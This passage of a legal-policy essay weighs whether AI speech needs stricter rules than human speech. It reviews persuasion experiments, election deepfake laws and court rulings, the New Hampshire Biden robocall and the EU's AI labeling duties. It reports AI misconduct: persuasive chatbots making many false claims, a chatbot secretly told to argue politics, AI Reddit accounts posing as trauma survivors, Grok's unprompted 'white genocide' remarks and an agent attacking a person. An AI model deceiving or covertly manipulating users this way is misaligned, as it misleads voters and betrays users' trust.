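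AI also changed what people did. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group after talking to AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to canvassers who had raised money for a living. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior, such as signing petitions.

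Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Comparisons with campaign advertising are less useful for deciding whether to hold AI speech to a stricter standard than human speech. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted at most a minute and could not answer questions, while the chatbot wrote about 600 words in response to what the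 participant wrote. The result may help a campaign manager decide how to spend money, but it does not separate the effect of AI from the effect of conversation.

### Voters and conspiracy theories

The psychologist Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether such conversations can change voters' views during real elections. Participants chatted briefly with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Another experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about ten points. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, these effects were larger than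 those usually reported for political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to listen, whereas voters at home can close the chat.

AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, compared with a group that chatted about something unrelated, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the AI's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

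Costello and others have since found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A law limiting how persuasive chatbots may be would therefore make them less able to either mislead people or correct them. Lawmakers who wanted to keep only the corrections would have to decide which beliefs are mistaken, and courts are most suspicious of restrictions that depend on such decisions.

### Why the most persuasive models make more false claims

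*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes AI persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A chat with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of the chat's effect remained a month later. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

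Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, almost 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. Models apparently run out of true claims when they have to make a great many. The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds.

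These results weaken the listeners' case for protecting AI output, because extra information helps people only if it is mostly right. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims that Hackenburg and colleagues counted in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt that the other side had made things up. This supports regulating accuracy, as Salib recommends, more than regulating persuasiveness. The same argument applies to human persuaders, some of whom were less accurate than the better models.

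### Tailoring a message to its reader

For a while, the best evidence about tailoring arguments to individuals came from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people spend about ten minutes debating another person or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

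When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent who had no details. Expressed as a share, GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 percent of the comparisons where they differed. The details did not make human opponents more persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. The researchers measured opinions only right after the debate, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasted.

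The experiment does not show that tailoring helped, although the original paper attributed the result to it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in September 2026 that they had made a calculation error, and that the difference between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them was not statistically significant.

The much larger *Science* study suggests that tailoring helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including training models on participants' demographic and political information. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. This is probably because a chatbot already responds to whatever its user says, so knowing that she is 45 and votes Conservative adds little. Human campaigns have long sent different leaflets to different streets, and a law that banned AI from tailoring political messages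 but allowed tailored leaflets would need better evidence than this.

### The cost of changing one mind

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the numbers needed to test whether AI persuasion is cheap. In its experiment on college tuition for immigrants, a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. At 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter. The computing for each conversation cost around 5 cents, so if the campaign spent nothing on recruiting people to talk to the chatbot, each lasting supporter would cost about $1.

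But people have to choose to talk to the AI. The researchers spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to chat and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63, or $3.68 with computing, so 20 conversations cost about $74. Offering participants a dollar reduced the cost of 20 conversations to $53. On Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, 20 conversations cost $48.

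| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per changed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, if attention were free | $0.05 | 5 points | $1 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, advertisement plus $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, advertisement only | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Video advertisement, most pessimistic expert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
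| Video advertisement, median expert | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |

Chen and colleagues compare their chatbot figures with $100 for ordinary advertising, but this comparison, which makes AI look cheaper, depends on an assumption that strongly favors AI. Twelve experts estimated how much of a video's effect in an experiment, where people had to watch it, would remain on YouTube. The researchers applied the lowest estimate, 1 percent, to the video but assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the laboratory. The median estimate was 14 percent. With that figure, as the last row shows, a new supporter costs about $7 by video, far less than by chatbot. Applying the same 14 percent to the chatbot would raise its cost per supporter from $74 to more than $500.

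The cost also depends on how much of the effect lasts. If only 15 percent of the initial 13 points survived, as in the later British experiments, the $74 would rise to about $190. Newer models are more persuasive, which lowers the cost. All of these figures equate a change of opinion on one policy with a vote, but many people who change their minds about tuition fees will still vote for the same party.

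A campaign would also struggle to reach enough people. Of 8,253 people who saw one of the advertisements, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to half of American adults would change 57,000 votes. That could decide a close state, but the campaign would have to pay to reach 130 million people.

Cheap AI persuasion may also help people with little money. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 cycle, and predicts that chatbots will reduce the disadvantage of poorly funded candidates. A rule that made AI persuasion expensive would protect the advantage of those who can already pay for canvassers.

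### A chatbot that argues in secret

A company that runs a popular chatbot does not have to buy its users' attention. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. A more careful company might influence its users without their noticing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 American voters. The participants used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

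Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to changes of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The chatbot had a chance to make its argument in only about 3.4 percent of the secret group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered the argument. Those who had more such conversations were no more persuaded. Participants in the secret group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

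This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it considerably weakens the fear of secret persuasion but doesn't remove it. One percentage point of 100 million users would be a million people, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on support might be zero. A company could also do more than add an instruction, for example by training a model to persuade or feeding it slanted sources. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

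### Networks of AI accounts

Covert groups cannot rely on people coming to them, so they go where people already talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. There is little good evidence about how well this works.

In the best-known experiment, which ran from late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. In a draft, the researchers said that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. They dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment. The comparison is weak because the researchers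 didn't randomly assign human and AI replies. Members of the forum have also agreed to consider changing their minds, which is unusual online.

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model to write articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, apparently because of AI, and readers in a survey found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study does not show how many Americans read the site or changed their views because of it.

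People can also flood public debate without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions more under real people's names without their consent.

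### Does persuasive or plentiful speech lose protection?

American law gives little weight to persuasiveness as a reason for restricting speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about drug companies that used pharmacy records to improve their sales pitches to doctors, the Supreme Court wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." Even the test for incitement depends on intent and imminence, and a persuasive speaker has the same rights as an unpersuasive one.

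The sheer volume of AI speech also gives the government little justification for restricting it. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down limits on campaign spending and called it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" to restrict some people's speech so that others can be heard better. Defenders of parity add that the printing press also multiplied speech, including lies. England responded by requiring a license to print, and modern free-speech law developed largely in opposition to that system.

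The reply is that the press did not change how much people could read in a day. In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), the law professor Tim Wu argues that American doctrine took shape when speech was scarce and listeners had attention to spare. Its standard remedy for a bad argument is counter-speech, meaning a better argument in response. That assumes somebody has time to write the response and the audience will see it. Wu points out that a government or a movement can now silence critics by drowning them out. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimate that people working for the Chinese government wrote around 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to change the subject. With AI, a much smaller group could do the same.

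Wu's argument is stronger than the one from persuasive power, but the experiments above give it little support. They measure whether an argument changes a reader's mind, whereas flooding can work even if nobody believes the posts, because it makes other speech harder to find. To justify a law, a government would need evidence that AI posts are having this effect on people's speech. Platforms also rank posts and filter spam, so a million posts may reach almost nobody, and AI can help people write and find both false claims and answers to them.

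European courts would take the persuasive power and volume of speech more seriously. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because of those media's influence and partly to stop wealthy groups from dominating debate. The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that wins an argument by listing facts would hardly fall under this ban. The secret instructions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues look more like deception, but a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in opinions about basic income is far from significant harm.

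### Rules on automation, impersonation and volume

A rule against all automated posting would be the hardest to justify from this evidence. It would cover earthquake alerts and the campaign volunteer whose agent posts for her, and none of the studies found that automation does harm when the account is open about it. Officials would also have to prove who or what wrote each post, which Branum describes as difficult.

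Impersonation is a better target for regulation. The Zurich accounts used invented personal experiences to seem authoritative, and the fake comments on internet rules used the names of real people. California's bot law, in force since 2019, already takes this approach. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or voting a certain way. The law requires intent, so it keeps the kind of fault requirement that protects human speakers. It is still stricter for AI, because a person who invents a career as a trauma counselor to win an argument online usually breaks no law. The stricter rule is justified because one operator can invent a thousand counselors who seem to agree with each other.

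Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. A rule requiring AI to identify itself would therefore help people know who is addressing them more than it would reduce persuasion, so a legislature could not easily defend it as protection against AI's superior arguments.

American law has long allowed limits on volume that apply regardless of the message. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on loud and raucous sound trucks, which could force everyone on a street to listen. The closest equivalent online is a channel that officials must read, such as a public consultation or a legislator's inbox. An agency could accept one comment per person and group identical ones together, whether a student's software or an AI agent had sent them. This parity standard would have dealt with most of the 18 million fake comments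 if the agency had also checked that the people named existed and had agreed. A general cap on political posts would be much harder to defend, because readers can scroll past a post more easily than residents can escape a loudspeaker, and the cap would also apply to a person who writes fifty posts a day about a local hospital closure.

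## Election deepfake laws and the rule on AI-voice robocalls

American lawmakers and regulators have already tried rules on impersonation and mass calling in elections. In 2024, California passed two laws against deepfakes of candidates, and a federal judge ruled against both within a year. Also in 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied an old law on automated phone calls to AI voices, and no court appears to have overturned that decision. In both cases, AI had been used to imitate a politician's voice saying things the politician never said.

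### The Harris parody and California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labeled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk shared the video on X without the label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. On September 17 he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued within minutes.

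AB 2839 applied to people who share deepfakes. In the months around an election, it banned realistic, digitally created or altered audio or video that showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, if the content was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fake depictions of election officials and voting machines that might undermine confidence in the result. The law applied only to people who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A similar requirement in defamation law protects reporters who make honest mistakes, but the requirement in AB 2839 didn't protect satirists, because they always know their material is false.

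People could share satire only with a label at least as large as any other text on the screen. Anyone who received a banned deepfake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

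### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against the whole law in August 2025 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). The law restricted speech because of its subject, so both sides agreed that strict scrutiny was the minimum. Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned deepfakes that made a candidate look corrupt but not ones that made her look heroic.

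Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections and that deepfakes threaten them. The state lost because it had not chosen the least restrictive means. Victims could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Mendez also suggested that California could have covered only falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, covered only falsehoods that actually interfered with voting, or let only the injured candidate sue, as defamation law does.

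Mendez also thought counter-speech could address much of the problem. The state's expert called political deepfakes "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for governments to answer. An expert for the challengers replied that people were already using X's crowdsourced Community Notes and the chatbot Grok to check facts on a large scale. Mendez said the state, which had the burden of proof, had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

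This is the least convincing part of his reasoning. If a fake recording appears the night before an election, a correction may not reach voters in time. Grok is also an odd tool to rely on for the truth, given its unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in 2025. But AB 2839 was a poor answer to last-minute fakes, because it began to apply 120 days before an election, when opponents still had months to reply.

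California argued that the law did not apply to real satire because satire does not pass for an authentic recording. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one, and at the final hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez concluded that the law was too vague, and added that nobody can reliably predict what will harm a candidate's chances. A fake video of a politician calling for open borders, for example, might please her supporters and anger everyone else.

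The labeling requirement did not save the law either. The label would have filled the whole screen on many videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but he found that the remaining rule would then require labels on jokes and not on serious deception.

The closest precedent for Kohls's video is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had published a made-up interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother, with a small line at the bottom of the page calling it a parody. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the damages Falwell had won, because no reader could reasonably have taken the interview as fact. Kohls also put absurd words in a public figure's mouth, but a cloned voice is easier to mistake for the real one than a printed interview is, especially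 after someone has removed the label. This is a good reason to worry about realistic fakes, but not a good reason to require a label that covers the picture.

Mendez's injunction stops California officials from enforcing AB 2839 against the people and companies that sued. Anyone else would have to bring a separate case, though Mendez's reasoning would help them.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez ruled against the platform law without deciding whether it violated free speech. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) holds that Section 230 overrides the law. The decision applied to only two social media platforms, according to Legal Newsline.

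This reasoning treats AI and human speech alike. Section 230 protects X when a user posts a deepfake, just as it does when a user types a lie, because somebody else supplied the content. It might not protect X if Grok had made the video.

California's appeal appears to concern only AB 2655. In January 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X answered that the law imposes a government system for regulating political content. The challengers also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment, so they could win even if the appeals court disagrees with Mendez about Section 230. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026.

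### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent in the 90 days before an election, if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence the result. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it in January 2025. She held that Kohls could not sue, because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. She also found that Franson had waited too long to claim that she needed urgent relief.

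Kohls's label therefore had opposite effects in the two states. In Minnesota, it made his videos too obviously fake for him to challenge the law. In California, the state's concession that a voter could believe the video helped him win.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Judge Provinzino had not abused her discretion in denying an injunction against Minnesota's deepfake law, but it did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The district court had put the constitutional claims in X's separate suit on hold during that appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 Provinzino rejected X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it ever spreads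 deepfakes to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as calling X "agnostic" about why its users post them. The law's intent requirement narrows it but also makes it harder to challenge, because few people will admit to a court that they plan to deceive voters.

Hawaii's Act 191 required only recklessness, making it a crime to distribute deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters". The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued together with Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck the law down on January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections (*Order (1) Granting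 Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Park largely followed Mendez, but she had doubts about viewpoint discrimination. Act 191 covered deepfakes that helped a candidate as well as those that hurt one, but she reasoned that candidates would sue only over the ones that hurt them. She also examined the alternatives more closely. Even the state's own expert agreed that voters with better media skills are less likely to believe political deepfakes. He objected mainly that teaching those skills would take more resources than a ban, which is not a good enough reason to restrict speech under strict scrutiny. The state's lawyer had also conceded that the law could reach a private message seen by one person. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire.

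Montana requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements that contain AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Three candidates filed complaints after a political committee, Accountability in State Government, added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked enforcement against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, because the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026) reported that the committee and Bartel could therefore use AI-generated advertisements in the November election. The flyers were much less obviously jokes than Kohls's video, so the ruling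 suggests that these laws have problems beyond their effect on comedians.

| Law | Latest ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Struck down, August 2025 | State cannot enforce it against those who sued |
| California AB 2655 | Overridden by Section 230, August 2025 | Appeal pending in the Ninth Circuit |
| Minnesota | Eighth Circuit declined to block it, February 2026 | In force, with its constitutionality undecided |
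| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down, January 2026 | Permanently blocked; no appeals ruling apparent |
| Montana SB 25 | Preliminary injunction, September 2026 | Blocked only for the committee and its treasurer |

### Why the law protects many political lies

The rulings against AB 2839 and Act 191 both draw on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Four justices said a false statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. They suggested an online list of medal winners as a less restrictive remedy, since anyone could then expose an impostor. Two other justices agreed with the result but would have applied a more lenient test.

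The justices distinguished Alvarez's boast from fraud, perjury and impersonating a government official, where the lie benefits the liar or harms someone else. Congress rewrote the medal law the following year to cover only people who lie about certain honors to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

Courts have been just as suspicious of general bans on campaign lies. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions, and in 2016 the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. Politicians had used such laws to file complaints against their critics during campaigns, and answering those complaints took time and money. The 2014 decision is a bad sign for Minnesota's deepfake law, because the same appeals court would review a final ruling on it.

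A deepfake of a candidate is partly a false statement and partly an impersonation. Readers of a leaflet claiming that a senator opposes pensions have to trust its author, but a fake recording of the senator appears to be direct evidence. Still, some deepfakes contain no false statements. In October 2025 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an AI video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words about a government shutdown that he had said to a reporter. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), a libel case about altered quotations, the Supreme Court asked whether the changes had materially altered the speaker's meaning. By that standard, the words in the Schumer video were accurate even though the performance was invented. AB 2839 focused on whether a recording was authentic, so it would have made little allowance for the accuracy of the words.

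### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their vote for November and suggested that voting in the primary would only help Republicans. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls and paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. He later said he had wanted to draw attention to the technology's dangers.

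On February 8 the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally forbids using an artificial or prerecorded voice in calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented. The FCC did not need a new law or a definition of deception. Its ruling mainly prevented callers from arguing that a voice is not artificial if it sounds human or can hold a conversation.

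In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for caller ID spoofing, not for using AI. He had made the calls appear to come from the number of a former state Democratic Party chair, which a separate federal law prohibits when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. Someone who imitated Biden's voice without AI and spoofed the number in the same way could have received the same fine. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case against it.

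New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for suppressing votes and impersonating a candidate, under laws that also apply whatever the technology. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognize it, and that Biden was not a candidate, because his name was not on the ballot. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so the acquittal does not establish that either argument was correct. Still, the case shows that a rule treating AI and human deception equally can be hard to enforce even in an obvious case.

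The League of Women Voters and three people who received the calls also sued Kramer and the companies involved under the robocall statute and the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims. Civil suits have a lower standard of proof than prosecutions, and the robocall statute lets plaintiffs recover at least $500 for each unlawful call without proving that the message deceived anyone.

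### Rules about delivery and rules about content

The robocall statute is easier to defend than AB 2839 because it applies regardless of what the voice says. If the real Joe Biden had recorded a truthful reminder to vote, a campaign would still have needed consent to play it to the same mobile phones. A regulator does not have to decide whether the message is a joke, whether it is true, or whom it might help.

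Congress added an exception to the statute for calls collecting debts owed to the government. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the consultants argued that this exception favored one kind of message and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole restriction on robocalls to mobile phones. The Court removed the exception and kept the restriction. Lower courts have likewise upheld state robocall laws that cover all subjects and struck down ones aimed at political messages, including an earlier law in Montana.

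The statute is nevertheless stricter for machines than for people. A volunteer who dials by hand and reads the same script needs no consent. Courts have accepted the difference because one machine can call thousands of phones, and because a recording cannot respond when someone asks it to stop. AI weakens the second reason, since a good voice agent can recognize a refusal and end the call, but it strengthens the first, since a campaign no longer needs volunteers to hold thousands of conversations at once.

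The FCC's ruling on AI-voice robocalls is more open to legal challenge than its fine. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the agency's reading of the statute. A judge could therefore decide independently whether a cloned voice is "artificial", though a ruling that it is not would be surprising.

A rule about delivery also does not cover most deception. The robocall rule is meant to protect people from unwanted calls, so it applies to election fraud only when the fraudster uses a phone. It would not have stopped Kramer from posting his recording on social media, and FCC rules allow political campaigns to make a limited number of recorded calls to home landlines without consent.

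### How much election deception used AI

Counts from 2024 suggest that AI was used in a small share of political deception. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organization, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about that year's presidential election and found that roughly 6 percent involved generative AI. "Cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or false captions, were about seven times as common. In June 2024, for example, a cropped video seemed to show Biden wandering away from other leaders at a summit in Italy, but he had turned to speak to parachutists outside the frame.

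In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some campaigns had used AI to translate speeches, and journalists in Venezuela had used AI presenters to avoid arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that in most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain identified only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024.

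These figures may miss the most convincing fakes and those sent in private messages, because researchers can count only the fakes that somebody has recognized. They also do not measure harm, and one fake call before a close vote could matter more than a hundred crude memes. Video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so the figures may be out of date. The Schumer video and the Montana flyers show that established political organizations have begun to use such material openly, but not how common it has become.

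If the 2024 proportions are roughly right, though, a law limited to AI would not cover most visual deception about elections. In Hawaii, the challengers' expert made a similar argument to Park, saying that written misinformation can be just as convincing and spread just as fast.

### Would a rule for all deception have done better?

One response is to cover human-made deception equally. Two state laws already did this in part. California's AB 2839 applied to anything "digitally created or modified", and Hawaii's Act 191 listed "digital technology" alongside AI, so both could reach a photograph that a person had edited without AI. The broader wording did not help either law in court. Park counted "digital technology" against Hawaii because the term was undefined and could cover even a minor change to a picture. The Minnesota and Ohio laws on campaign lies applied to all media, and they failed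 too.

Treating AI and human speech equally removes the objection that the state has singled out a tool while allowing the same lie in another form. But it also restricts more speech, which makes the law harder to justify under strict scrutiny. AB 2839's main fault was covering too many kinds of falsehood, including jokes and harmless inventions, and extending it to text or human impressionists would have made that worse.

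A rule that treats AI and human speech alike would do better if it covered only lies about how to vote. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images, made without AI, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 under a federal conspiracy law, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved he conspired with anyone. A statute against the lie itself would not have required a conspiracy, and it would have applied in the same way if he had used AI.

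The fake Biden call is harder to fit into that rule. It gave no false date or polling place, and its suggestion that people save their vote was as much bad advice as a false statement about procedure. Its plainest lie was about who was speaking. A second narrow rule could forbid posing as a candidate or official, by any method, to stop people from voting. It would have to cover unofficial primaries and politicians who are not on the ballot, the two gaps that Kramer's defense relied on. It could leave out obvious parody and fakes that only argue for or against a candidate. Kohls could then publish his video without a label, and a human impressionist who made Kramer's call would break the law just as Kramer would.

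## Europe's duty to label AI-generated content

A federal judge stopped California from making satirists label their deepfakes, but the European Union now requires labels on a much wider range of AI content. Most of these duties, set out in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, began to apply on August 2, 2026. Identical content made by a person needs no label. The main exception to the labeling requirement is AI-generated text that a person has checked and taken responsibility for.

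### What chatbots must tell users

Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Deployers, the people and organizations that use AI professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes and some published text.

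A provider can leave out the chatbot notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding tool for professional programmers qualifies, but a chatbot that anyone can use, including children, does not. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and health advice. A sentence in the terms of use does not count as notice. The chatbot must also say that it is AI whenever a user asks, which Character.AI's Characters allegedly failed to do.

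The Commission also wants AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. That would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who at first could not find out who was running the agent that attacked him. But Article 50 mentions only telling people that they are dealing with AI, so a court might not accept this addition.

### Hidden marks and the code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the marking duty by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by six independent experts, including Bontcheva, Pedreschi and Riess. For images, audio and video, the code generally requires two hidden marks. One is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file that shows whether AI made or altered the content. The other is a watermark in the content that software can detect but people cannot notice.

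Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A model can add one by slightly favoring certain words in a pattern a detector recognizes. This works poorly on short passages, and the code exempts text under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Providers must also offer a detection tool, usually for free.

A screenshot may not preserve a file's metadata, and rewriting a passage can weaken its watermark, so a missing mark does not prove that a person made the content.

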